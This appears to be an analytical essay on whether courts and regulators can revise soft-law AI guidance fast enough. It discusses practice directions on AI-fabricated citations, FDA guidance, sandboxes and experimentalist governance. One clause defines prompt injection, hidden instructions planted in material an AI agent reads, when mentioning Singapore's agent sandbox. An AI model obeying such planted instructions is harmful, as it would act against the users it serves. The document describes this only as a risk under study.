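# Revisable soft-law guidance for AI: whether courts and agencies can learn fast enough

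## What soft-law guidance is and how it comes to govern AI

Soft law consists of published expectations about conduct that nobody can directly enforce as law, although a person who ignores them may still face legal consequences. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or rule of court that people must obey and can change only through a formal procedure. Many countries still govern artificial intelligence mostly by soft law. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives India and Australia as examples, and describes how soft law can become binding. The European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive statute on AI, took up principles that an EU expert group had published as voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019.

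Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* adopts a broad definition of soft law from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. It includes professional guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct. Courts and regulators also issue soft law, and they have more power over people who ignore it. An industry body can do little to a company that ignores its code, but a judge who publishes an expectation may later hear the case of a lawyer who ignored it and decide who pays the costs.

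Much of what courts have published about AI addresses fabricated citations, which are references to cases or other sources that do not exist. A language model composes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a realistic name, year and page number for a case that does not exist. A user who doesn't check the citation may then file it with the court. The best-known instance is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, which contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*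 (Hicks, 2026), but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Specialist legal software does not remove the risk. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article which found that research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Practice directions and standing orders

A practice direction, which some courts call a practice note or a notice, is a court's instruction on how to conduct cases before it. In England and Wales, section 5 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997, *Rules and directions*, governs who may give one. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Directions*, the Lord Chief Justice holds the power for the civil courts and has nominated the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge, to use it. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, must approve most directions, but not those that consist of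 guidance on interpreting the law or making judicial decisions. The power includes varying or revoking earlier directions, whoever gave them, and judges use it often. The Ministry of Justice announced the 192nd update to the civil practice directions for 31 December 2025, an average of about seven a year since the current rules began in 1999.

These directions are "soft" in the sense that judges can easily rewrite them, but a party who ignores one can lose the case. Under the case-management rules that the Ministry of Justice publishes, a judge may order a party who breached a practice direction without good reason to pay money into court, and may strike out a claim or defence for non-compliance.

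Canada's Federal Court has penalised people under a practice direction written for AI. In a 2023 notice, the court began requiring anyone who filed AI-generated content to declare that AI had helped prepare the document. Its May 2024 practice direction kept this requirement, and the declaration must appear in the document's first paragraph. In *Hussein* (Federal Court of Canada, 2025), decided in June, an immigration lawyer had relied on invented cases and admitted using AI only after four directions from the court. Associate Judge Catharine Moore ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally, writing that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use". Moore contrasted this with Ontario's binding rule, which requires lawyers to certify that every authority in a written argument is authentic, whether or not AI was used.

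Just over two weeks later another judge of the Federal Court of Canada (2025) removed an entire motion record from the court file and awarded $500 in costs against Munchang Choi, a litigant without a lawyer. Choi had cited a non-existent case and made no declaration, despite having learned of the direction in an earlier proceeding. Both cases involved an invented authority as well as a missing declaration, so neither settles what would happen to someone who used AI without declaring it but made no errors. Chief Justice Paul Crampton has threatened costs for undisclosed use in itself, according to Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. The sums have also grown. In March 2026 the court ordered an Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house counsel to pay solicitor-client costs, which come close to the opponent's full legal bill,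 over AI-invented case law, according to Singh (2026) in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*.

Courts can issue or amend such a document quickly. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued its AI practice note on 14 May 2026 and brought it into force the same day, with a warning that inaccurate documents could lead to costs orders. The note replaced guidelines from May 2024, which the court had left in place for two years even though it could act in a day. New South Wales revised its guidance sooner. The NSW Bar Association's *Supreme Court Practice Note on Use of Generative AI* (2024) records that the state's chief justice issued an AI practice note on 21 November 2024, to take effect the following February. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) announced amendments on 28 January, six days before the note took effect, along with matching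 changes to the binding court rules. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopts the higher court's text, including any later amendments, so one edit now changes the guidance in both courts.

In the United States, a single judge can go further alone by issuing a standing order, an instruction that applies to all cases before that judge. Barker (2024), a federal trial judge, surveyed all 603 active federal district judges and found that 434 of them (72%) had at least one. The data date from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, so they show how common standing orders already were when judges began to worry about AI.

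Standing orders appeal to judges because they are faster to make and change than the alternatives Barker describes. A judge can write or withdraw one in an afternoon. To change a national rule of procedure, an advisory committee discusses a proposal in public and opens it to comment for six months. The proposal then needs approval from a standing committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy body) and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has a set period to veto it. A local rule, which applies across one judicial district, also needs public notice and comment.

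Judges can issue standing orders quickly, but enforcement is weaker. Under the federal rules, a judge may not penalise anyone for breaching a requirement found only in a standing order unless that person had actual notice of it in the particular case. An entry in the case's docket counts as notice, but posting the order on the court's website does not. Reviewing courts have also held that district-wide requirements must go through notice and comment, even if the district court calls them "orders".

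### Agency guidance and sandboxes

Agency guidance is a document in which a regulator explains how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers, without making a new binding rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI, is unusually explicit about this. Under its regulation on guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA", and a company may take a different approach that complies with the statutes and regulations. FDA's *Guidances* web page describes them as the agency's "current thinking" and as recommendations only.

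How fast the FDA can change a guidance document depends on its class. Level 1 guidance covers first interpretations of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues and highly controversial issues, and the agency ordinarily invites public comment before putting it into effect. Level 2 guidance covers existing practice and minor changes, and it can take effect at once. A company faces no formal consequence for ignoring either class, but in practice guidance carries some weight inside the agency. Lietzan (2020), in *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan*, submitted to the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, wrote that FDA staff are "somewhat bound", because agency lawyers use the regulation to force a review of decisions that depart from guidance. A company that chooses its own route should therefore expect to explain itself to officials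 who start from the published one. This is one person's experience of one agency, but in the courts, too, a document's formal label is a poor guide to its consequences.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, often with advice or some relief from enforcement. Britain launched the first in 2015, for financial technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set one up. Usually a statute or a regulator creates the scheme, firms apply and explain why they fit, and the regulator admits a group of perhaps four to twenty. Testing lasts between three months and two years, with regular contact between the regulator and the firms. At the end, the regulator often writes up the lessons, either for the public or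 only for other parts of government. It can change the focus with each intake, as France's data protection authority does by picking a new theme every year.

A sandbox has the opposite legal effect to a practice direction, because it loosens binding rules for participants. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant up to two years of exemptions from state law, capped fines and time to fix breaches. Participation is voluntary, and firms that stay out remain under the ordinary law. A Utah waiver gives no protection from federal law or from other states' laws, such as California's.

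### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Brookings argued in 2020 that AI has this problem because Congress and federal agencies work on a scale of years, while the AI landscape was "changing by the month". An agency often needs more than a year just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. Brookings still favoured binding rules where failures can seriously harm people and products develop about as slowly as laws do, as with self-driving cars.

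Even if lawmaking were faster, regulators would still lack knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when it is still easy to change, too little is known about its effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Revisable guidance could help by making an early guess easy to correct, but only if someone corrects it before people have built their routines around the first version.

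Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about 3.5-fold during the six-month comment period for a US federal rule. Cheaper systems reach more people, including those who cannot afford a lawyer, so the group a court is writing for changes while the court is still drafting.

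The errors also change. Robert reports that Charlotin's database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin largely credits to better models and tools. The counts come from court decisions, which follow the filings by weeks or months and cover only what somebody noticed, so the true decline could be larger or smaller. Other errors may be replacing invented cases, and checking that a case exists does not catch them. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Hicks adds real cases cited for points they do not support and real cases that a higher court has since set aside.

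AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, are a larger change. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (*Fortune*, December 2026) described them as able to browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Victoria's practice note, less than seven months old by then, defines generative AI as software that generates content "based on a user's prompts". Its privacy section concerns information that users enter into a tool, and its checking duties are written for drafts that a person reads before filing.

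An agent with access to a lawyer's mailbox can pick up confidential material that nobody typed in, and it may send the other side a message that nobody has read. Under the note, a lawyer must also be ready to identify which parts of a document AI produced, which is hard when the agent chose the cases, summarised the evidence and wrote the first draft. The note still makes court users responsible for their documents however they prepared them, and its general definition of AI allows for systems with differing levels of autonomy, so a judge could read it to cover agents. Victoria's chief justice, Richard Niall, has promised that the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) will "continue to adapt" its practice as the technology evolves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Singapore opened a sandbox in July 2025 that covers agents and two of their particular risks: data leaks, and prompt injection,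 in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read.

### Where opinion divides

Supporters of experimentalist governance, a method of setting provisional goals, comparing local results and revising the goals, believe courts and agencies can learn from experience with soft-law guidance. Others defend such guidance only as the fastest tool available, without promising that anyone will learn from it. Advocates of binding rules reply that people who stand to lose by complying will ignore nonbinding guidance. Some lawyers think new instruments add little because existing duties, such as the duty not to mislead a court, already cover what people do with AI.

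Much depends on whether courts and agencies revise their guidance as they gain experience or publish it and leave it unchanged, and equally on whether people follow it. Courts also have different requirements, which may allow useful comparisons or may only confuse lawyers who work in several jurisdictions. Some object that judges and officials should not steer the public through documents that no legislature has approved.

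## The case for experimentalist governance

The most hopeful account of revisable guidance comes from Charles Sabel, a professor of law and social science at Columbia University, and a changing group of co-authors. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) argued that American public affairs had become too complex, varied and volatile for a statute, an agency rule or a judgment to settle most cases in advance. When lawmakers used general language instead, they only invited interested groups to bend it. Dorf and Sabel proposed that local bodies choose their own methods, provided they share what they learn with others facing similar problems. They saw this already happening in fields as different as nuclear safety, community policing and military procurement.

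The philosophy behind experimentalist governance goes back to John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who wanted governments to treat policies as "working hypotheses" and change them as their consequences became visible. Sabel and Simon (2017), in *Democratic Experimentalism*, concede that Dewey had trouble turning this idea into institutions. They find the mechanisms he lacked in organisations such as Toyota's factories and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Workers there may depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose, but they must report the departure. The report triggers a review, and if the reviewers agree with the worker, they rewrite the rule. An ordinary bureaucracy punishes or ignores the departure and leaves the rule unchanged.

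### The experimentalist cycle

In *Learning from Difference*, a study of how the European Union makes rules, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) describe experimentalist governance as a four-step cycle.

1. A central body and the local units agree on broad goals, such as full employment or "good water status", and on ways to measure progress. In the EU the local units are usually national ministries or regulators.
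2. The local units pursue those goals as they see fit.
3. In return for that freedom they report regularly on their results, and their peers compare them with the results of units that chose other means.
4. The participants revise the goals, the measures and the procedure itself, and bring in newcomers whose views have turned out to matter. Then the cycle starts again.

Each step depends on the ones before it. Nobody can compare the reports without an agreed measure, and there is little to compare if every unit has to do the same thing. A body that rewrites its text without looking at any reports has not completed the cycle, though the change may be sensible.

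Sabel and Zeitlin describe the steps as functions that many kinds of institution could perform. In a court system, an annual meeting of judges could carry out the third step without a special commission, provided the judges brought figures and compared them.

The EU's law on environmental impact assessment, one of Sabel and Zeitlin's own cases, went through all four steps. A 1985 directive set the goal that national authorities consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. Member states had considerable room to decide how, and could set their own thresholds for which projects needed an assessment. They had to tell the European Commission their thresholds and share their experience. Every five years the Commission had to report on how the directive was working, drawing on national reports, questionnaires and consultants' research.

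Those reviews found a major weakness in the assessments, which described the effects of the developer's chosen scheme without seriously considering alternatives. An amendment in 1997 therefore required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and give reasons for their choice. That amendment and another in 2003 also widened the public's rights to information and participation. A separate directive in 2001, which drew on lessons from the same reviews, extended assessment from single projects to plans and programmes.

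Scholars disagree about whether this protected the environment. Sabel and Zeitlin quote Andrea Lenschow, who called the directive one of the worst implemented pieces of environmental legislation, and Scott and Holder, who saw recent signs that assessments were steering decisions away from some harmful projects. The case does show fairly clearly that a rule changed because a review found a specific fault in it. It also shows that the method can be slow, since twelve years passed between the directive and its first amendment. At that pace, a court that issued an AI notice in 2023 would make its first correction in 2035.

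A second case comes closer to soft law. In May 2001, national water officials set up the Common Implementation Strategy, a forum that the EU's 2000 Water Framework Directive had not provided for. Its working groups write nonbinding guidance on matters such as how to measure good water status, and they treat it as permanently open to revision. Officials review the forum's structure every two years and have changed it as a result. Some of the guidance, including that on national reporting, could later become binding through a committee procedure. But Sabel and Zeitlin were writing eight years before the directive's 2015 deadline, so they describe the process and say little about its effect on the rivers. They acknowledge that, for all their cases, the evidence then available did not allow a full assessment of whether the new institutions were effective.

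### The conditions that favour it

Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions that make the method possible, and consider both quite undemanding. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policymakers recognise they do not know how to reach their declared goals. If they already knew, experiments would waste time. The second is a spread of power in which no single actor can impose a preferred solution without taking account of the others. An actor who could do so would have little reason to listen to the results.

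Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, use "uncertainty" as the economist Frank Knight did, to mean contingencies that nobody can calculate, unlike risks with known odds. They argue that under such uncertainty, officials discover what a policy should aim at while carrying it out. They contrast this with market-style regulation such as tradable pollution permits, which works best when the regulator can say at the start how much pollution is acceptable.

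AI in litigation easily meets the first condition. When Canada's Federal Court chose a declaration and Ontario chose a certificate, neither could have known which would prevent more errors. The second condition is harder to meet. It fails within a single court, where a chief justice can impose a practice note without persuading anyone first. It does hold between courts, because nobody has that power over all of them.

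Experimentalist governance sounds promising because Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, consider it especially well suited to international fields where no sovereign can set common goals. Yet the method still needs a centre to collect reports and organise the comparison, and courts in different countries, or in different American states, answer to no common body that could make them report. This is a problem for courts because there may be no centre where approaches vary, and a strong centre may not need to experiment.

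### Peer review as a form of accountability

Under ordinary accountability, a legislature tells an agency what to do and then checks whether the agency did it. This breaks down when the legislature has only a vague idea of what it wants, because it has no precise instruction to check against, and a local departure from the expected course may turn out to be an improvement.

Sabel and Zeitlin's alternative draws on a 2003 study of EU administration by Nicolaides and colleagues. An official with discretion must explain each decision, show how it considered the effects on others, and face both legal challenge and periodic peer review. Peers conduct the review because only they know enough to judge the explanation. An official can therefore pass after departing from a guideline, or fail after following it without thinking.

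The EU's 2002 rules for telecommunications work partly in this way. National regulators must send the Commission and one another any draft measure that could affect the single market, and must take account of their comments. If they do not follow a Commission recommendation, they must explain why. The Commission can also make a regulator withdraw a draft that would unduly restrict trade, so the peers have some authority behind them.

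Sabel and Zeitlin admit that peer review can fail when used alone. Participants may ignore its recommendations, take part only for show, or adjust their figures to look good. Sabel and Simon give "teaching to the test" as an example of people adapting to a measure in ways that defeat its purpose. They propose revising the measures along with everything else, but this helps only if someone notices the manipulation.

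### Penalty defaults

The theory relies on the penalty default to make people take part honestly. A penalty default is an outcome so unattractive that the parties prefer to cooperate and find something better. The idea comes from a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. If a contract doesn't specify damages, courts can hold the seller liable only for foreseeable losses. A buyer whose factory will stop if one part arrives late therefore has a reason to tell the seller this before they sign. Most parties might not have chosen this rule, but it leads the buyer to share information they would otherwise have kept back.

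Sabel and Simon's favourite example in regulation is the US Endangered Species Act, which forbids development that would damage the habitat of a listed species. A developer can get an exception by committing to an adequate conservation plan, and one of the main tests of adequacy is whether the people affected approve of it. The ban gives the developer a reason to negotiate a plan with people who know more, so officials do not need to know the best plan for each site.

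The EU's electricity forum, founded in Florence in 1998, applied similar pressure to governments and companies. Regulators, ministries, network operators and consumer groups met there twice a year to work out common arrangements. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to use its powers over competition, mergers and state aid. The threat kept the parties talking because they feared the unpredictable results of competition law, especially over charges for sending power across borders. Competition law could not have produced the detailed arrangements the forum was negotiating, because it works case by case and after the event.

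Because of devices like these, Sabel and Simon reject the common view that experimentalism is a branch of soft law. Some of the regimes they describe exclude firms from valuable markets or prosecute them for false reports. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that has protected the ozone layer since 1989, lets governments adjust their methods but is backed by trade sanctions, particularly against states that fail to report accurately. Sabel and Simon credit it with remarkable results. Strict reporting rules allow such a regime to be flexible about what its members do.

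Most AI guidance is not that strict with the people who issue it. In *Hussein*, the Federal Court of Canada penalised a lawyer for not declaring the use of AI, but the declaration would have informed only one judge about one document. A penalty default in Sabel's sense would press courts and lawyers to work out a better rule together.

### Objections and replies

Super (2008), in *Laboratories of Destitution*, argues that the United States has already tried experimentalist governance in its antipoverty programmes, and that it failed. Since the 1960s, antipoverty law has handed programmes to states and private providers, invited local participation, and replaced individual rights with case-by-case problem-solving. In Super's account, these features weakened the programmes and contributed to what low-income people suffered during and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Super argues that they also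 helped to prevent a national response, despite intense public concern and support for action from leading politicians of both parties. Super writes that almost all the real progress came from centralised decisions with little participation or experiment.

Super traces the failure to the theory's assumptions. The theory requires agreement about what the problem is and whether government should act, reliable measures of success, plenty of time, no pressing need for a central decision, and deliberation that takes almost no resources. Super also questions the evidence, because the theory's supporters picked their own case studies and most were too recent to show whether the results would last.

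Supporters argue that experimentalist governance does not depend on settled agreement. Liebman and Sabel, writing about American school reform, claim that the method can make progress on apparently intractable problems without a rich consensus on the ultimate goals of education. Sabel and Zeitlin likewise treat consensus as provisional. People need it to act now, but Sabel and Zeitlin expect disagreement to produce the next round of ideas. This argument is plausible when people disagree about methods, but less convincing when one side does not want the programme to exist, which is closer to the situation Super describes.

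Another possible reply is that antipoverty law never properly tested the theory, because it allowed local freedom without disciplined comparison, which is half the method. Super grants that the programmes did not follow every step. But if every failure can be blamed on a missed step, no failure can count against the theory. Sabel and Simon are more candid in their 2011 article, which cites Super and says that distrust of local discretion "can only be resolved in practice".

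Some of Super's assumptions cause little trouble for AI in court. Nobody defends fabricated citations, and courts plainly have authority over what people file. The serious problem is time, because the tools may change before anyone finishes comparing results. The comparison might also never begin. Wiseman and Owen, who study experimentation by American states, point out that officials who fear failure avoid trying things, and that each state can wait and copy what works elsewhere. Federal agencies designed and ran most of the rigorous experiments in their case studies. Judges face the same incentives as state officials, since a judge who tries an unusual AI requirement gets the complaints, while other courts can learn from the result without them.

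*Democratic Experimentalism or Capitalist Synchronization* raises the opposite worry about speed. In this critique, the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that Sabel and colleagues do not take the traditional virtues of the rule of law seriously enough, and that their proposals may simply synchronise the legal system with a high-speed economy rather than tame capitalism. If so, revisable law has a serious drawback, because it favours those who have the resources to take part in every revision. Fixed, general rules protect people who cannot follow every change or attend every consultation. Software companies and large law firms can send someone to a consultation on a court's AI notice, but people who represent themselves usually cannot attend.

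Sabel and Simon reply that good design can reduce the imbalance. A neutral chair can make sure that everyone is heard, and weaker participants can receive money for research and advice. The default rule can also favour the weaker side, as the Endangered Species Act does by stopping the developer until a plan is in place. And the designers can rule out some results from the start, such as explicit racial discrimination or taking the property of someone who is not at the table. But they accept that some anxiety will remain, because it is rarely possible to specify in advance how inequality will affect the outcome. On the rule of law, Sabel and Zeitlin answer that constantly having to give public reasons also restrains officials, even while the rules keep changing. This protects people who read the reasons, but it does much less for a litigant who files under last year's version of a notice.

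The EU work has drawn criticism, including in a 2012 symposium in *Regulation & Governance* on a book that Sabel and Zeitlin had edited two years earlier. In *Experimentalist governance in the EU*, Tanja Börzel asks whether the concept differs from existing ones, how common such governance is, how it affects policy, and whether it eases or worsens the EU's democratic deficit. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, considers how the method relates to hierarchy and argues that judging its contribution to democracy requires more attention to elected representation. Rhodes, in *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a review of a later book, notes that scholars still disagree about whether such governance is pervasive even inside the EU.

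The objection about hierarchy is that companies bargain sensibly in forums like Florence because officials will otherwise decide for them. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy." On this view, the Commission's threats produced the cooperation, and mutual learning explains little of it.

Sabel and Zeitlin had already addressed this in 2007. In the shadow of hierarchy, they say, the parties bargain for something better than the tolerable solution officials could produce themselves. In their cases, the threat worked because the official solution would have been unworkable. The Florence example supports them, since competition law could not have set the technical arrangements. The distinction also applies to courts, but there it mostly favours the critics. A judge can write a workable AI requirement alone, and lawyers who comment on a draft know that the judge will decide.

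Sabel and Zeitlin argue that when experts must defend their choices in public against other experts, outsiders gain material they can use to challenge them, and that this may clear the way for more democratic institutions later. This is a weaker claim than their critics sometimes suppose, since they do not call peer review democratic in itself.

### The cycle applied to AI

De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, applied these ideas to AI for the think tank Demos Helsinki and Open Loop, a policy programme backed by Meta. They present experiment as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma because it lets regulators gather information earlier in a technology's life and keep several approaches going at once, which reduces the risk of choosing badly.

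Their survey of earlier attempts is less encouraging. Governments were slow to adopt experimental laws and tended to do so after the critical stage of innovation had passed. Controlled policy trials had clear methods but rarely brought the interested parties together. Design workshops included more people but seldom spread beyond the policy labs that ran them. The programme recommending provisional rules belongs to a company that has an interest in them because it has products to regulate, though these findings are mostly unfavourable to the approach.

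A hypothetical court notice shows what the full cycle would require. Suppose several trial courts in one country agree to work together on AI in written submissions.

The first step requires a goal that is separate from the means of reaching it. A rule that lawyers must declare their use of AI is a means. The goal might be that judges and opponents can rely on every authority and quotation in a document. The courts would then need a measure, such as the share of filings that contain a false authority or quotation, and the same figure from before the notice took effect. They would also want to measure the burden, for instance by counting how many filings by litigants in person the registry rejects. They would label the notice provisional and set a date for its review.

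In the second step, the courts would try different means. One might require a declaration, another might require a certificate that the filer had checked each authority, a third might require links to the sources, and a fourth might require nothing beyond existing duties. A judge who departed from the local version would record the departure and the reason, as Toyota's workers do, so that others could learn from it.

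The third step is the most laborious. Counting only the errors that somebody happened to notice would make the most vigilant court look like the worst, so every court would have to check a random sample of filings using the same definition. The samples would also have to be large, because the errors are rare. Suppose that one filing in 1,000 contains a false authority and that a declaration rule halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the courts would need about

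(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005) ÷ (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

filings under each rule. A court that checked 5,000 filings a quarter would need more than two years to reach that number, and by then many of the filers would be using different tools. Ten such courts under each rule could do it in one quarter. The rates are invented, and if one filing in 100 contained an error, about 4,700 filings would be enough. But at anything like the lower rate a single court cannot learn much from its own numbers, however often it rewrites its notice. Once the figures were in, judges from the other courts would question each court about its results, including why particular errors had got through.

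The fourth step requires a revision traceable to the comparison. If the courts with a declaration rule did no better than the rest, they would drop it and publish the figures that persuaded them. They would also invite people the first version had overlooked, such as advice centres that help litigants in person, to take part in the revision. An amendment that cites no results from any court would not complete the cycle, even if it improved the notice.

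Someone also has to make the courts do all this. Dorf and Sabel gave judges the job of checking whether an agency had pooled and spread what it learned, but here the judges are running the experiment, so the check would have to come from an appeal court, a judicial council or the notice itself. The notice could set a penalty default that requires lawyers to attach a full copy of every authority they cite unless the courts publish their comparison by the review date. The extra work for lawyers and extra paper for judges would give both a reason to produce the figures. Litigants in person would have to be exempt, since they have no say over whether the courts report.

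## Soft law for speed, or binding rules that can be updated

A court that never collects any figures can still defend its AI notice by arguing that binding rules from lawmakers would have come too late. Critics reply that hasty guidance tends to stay in place for years, and that lawmakers can build revision into a binding rule from the start.

### A second-best tool

Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls soft law a "second best solution" that is "often the only game in town". Besides the pacing problem, Marchant gives several reasons why ordinary regulation suits AI badly. AI spans many industries and agency jurisdictions. Some of the concerns it raises, such as lost jobs and biased algorithms, were outside every existing agency's authority. Governments also hesitate to restrain an industry in which they compete with other countries. Soft law avoids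 much of this because any organisation can write it, amend it without a formal rulemaking and apply it across borders.

Marchant acknowledges that the "good guys" comply with soft law and the "bad guys" don't. Codes are often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and some organisations adopt one mainly to appear to be dealing with a problem. Even a good code reassures the public less than government regulation does.

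Other supporters of soft law have fewer reservations about it. Huddleston (2019), in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, argues that informal policymaking has helped technologies that outdated rules might have derailed, but acknowledges concerns that agencies could abuse it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer is known for defending "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. In May 2022 he posted a draft on the right governance default for AI on the blog Technology Liberation Front, as part of a study of flexible governance. Thierer sees the lack of binding rules as mostly an advantage, whereas Marchant would pursue them wherever they are feasible.

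Marchant also predicted no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless perhaps a disaster provoked it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act just over two years later, in April 2021, without a disaster having prompted it. The forecast has been more accurate for the United States, which still has no comparable statute.

Soft law can be slow too. South Korea's government began a robot ethics charter in 2007, and Marchant notes that no final version had appeared online. The IEEE, an engineering society that writes technical standards, launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and planned to finish the fourteen resulting standards by the end of 2021. Getting hundreds of experts to agree on a document takes years, even if it isn't binding.

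### What 634 programmes contained

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, led an effort to catalogue AI soft law. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the method. The team ran a scoping review, a wide search that maps what exists on a subject, and kept any programme that met their definition of soft law, dealt with governing or managing AI, and appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634 programmes from more than 60 countries and regions, coded each on 14 variables, and labelled its text with 15 themes and 78 sub-themes.

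Almost all of the soft-law programmes were recent, with only 20 dating from 2001 to 2014. Most were also general. Recommendations and strategies (344) and statements of principles (158) made up 79% of the total. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, and 12 were voluntary bans or moratoriums. The public sector wrote 36% of the programmes, more than any other group, according to Gutierrez and Marchant's summary of the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

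Only about 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. The count is generous, because a staff training scheme or an internal committee was enough to qualify. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant took this as proof that soft law is no panacea. Programmes seemed to be more effective when they had credible indirect enforcement and when they were seen as legitimate.

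The database is limited evidence for the argument from speed. It stops three years before ChatGPT, and it records what programmes promised, which may differ from what anyone did. The published summaries also don't report how many of the 634 programmes had ever been revised, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether soft law is better because people can update it quickly.

"Soft Law 2.0", the proposal that came out of this work, would build incentives and enforcement mechanisms into every programme from the start. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) also published a law-journal article under that name. They have three kinds of incentive in mind. A company may follow a voluntary code to avoid stricter law, as video-game publishers did when they created their own age ratings. A company or researcher may need something available only to those who comply, such as insurance, a research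 grant or publication in a leading journal. Stem cell researchers follow agreed standards partly because the top journals require it. A company may also care about its reputation, which independent certificates, rankings and labels can affect.

Existing law can also put some pressure on companies to follow voluntary codes. Marchant suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it. A court deciding an injury claim could treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care required.

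Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to deal with the confusion of overlapping codes. It would collect programmes in one place, look for gaps and contradictions, and score each programme against its own goals. This would provide some of the comparison that experimentalists want, but Marchant leaves open who would pay for the committee and how it would earn trust.

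Marchant acknowledges that these incentives have a limit. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work together or improve their image, but following an AI guideline may mean giving up profit, for instance by not building systems that manipulate people. Courts have an easier task, since they can already penalize a lawyer who ignores a practice direction.

### Singapore and Japan

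The best examples for supporters of soft law are Singapore and Japan, which kept rewriting theirs. Hagemann's *From Soft Law to Soft Power* traces the two countries' frameworks up to 2024. Hagemann works on AI policy at IBM but did not write the paper on its behalf, and had funding from a centre for industry self-regulation.

Singapore drafted its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2018, released the first edition in early 2019 and updated it a year later. It gives organisations practical advice on managing data, checking algorithms for fairness and deciding who is accountable. After ChatGPT's release, Singapore kept this framework and wrote a companion, the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, publishing a draft in January 2024 and the final version that May. The companion drew on earlier discussion papers and added suggested practices for testing the safety of generative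 models.

Japan issued ethics guidelines in 2019. That year, its economy ministry began considering a more practical set, which it published in July 2021. In April 2024, the economy and communications ministries published *AI Guidelines for Business*, which merged earlier documents. Japan therefore produced three generations of guidance in five years, though the second took about two years to write.

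Both countries also used soft law abroad, where a national statute would have had little reach. Singapore led work on an AI guide for Southeast Asian countries, and in late 2023 it and the US standards agency mapped its framework onto the American one. Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, to get agreement on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process.

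In Japan, the guidance has acquired some force. According to lawyers at Baker McKenzie, nobody has a general duty to follow the guidelines on AI and data contracts in agriculture, but a farmer who buys smart equipment with a government subsidy must have a service contract that complies with them. Japan enacted an AI statute in June 2025, but it asks businesses to cooperate and sets no penalties.

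This record shows that governments can keep soft law up to date. It doesn't show why they changed each version, or whether companies behaved differently afterwards. Hagemann reports no results from the 2019 framework that shaped the 2020 edition, and says that these countries' experience implementing their frameworks has received very little attention.

### When guidance goes stale

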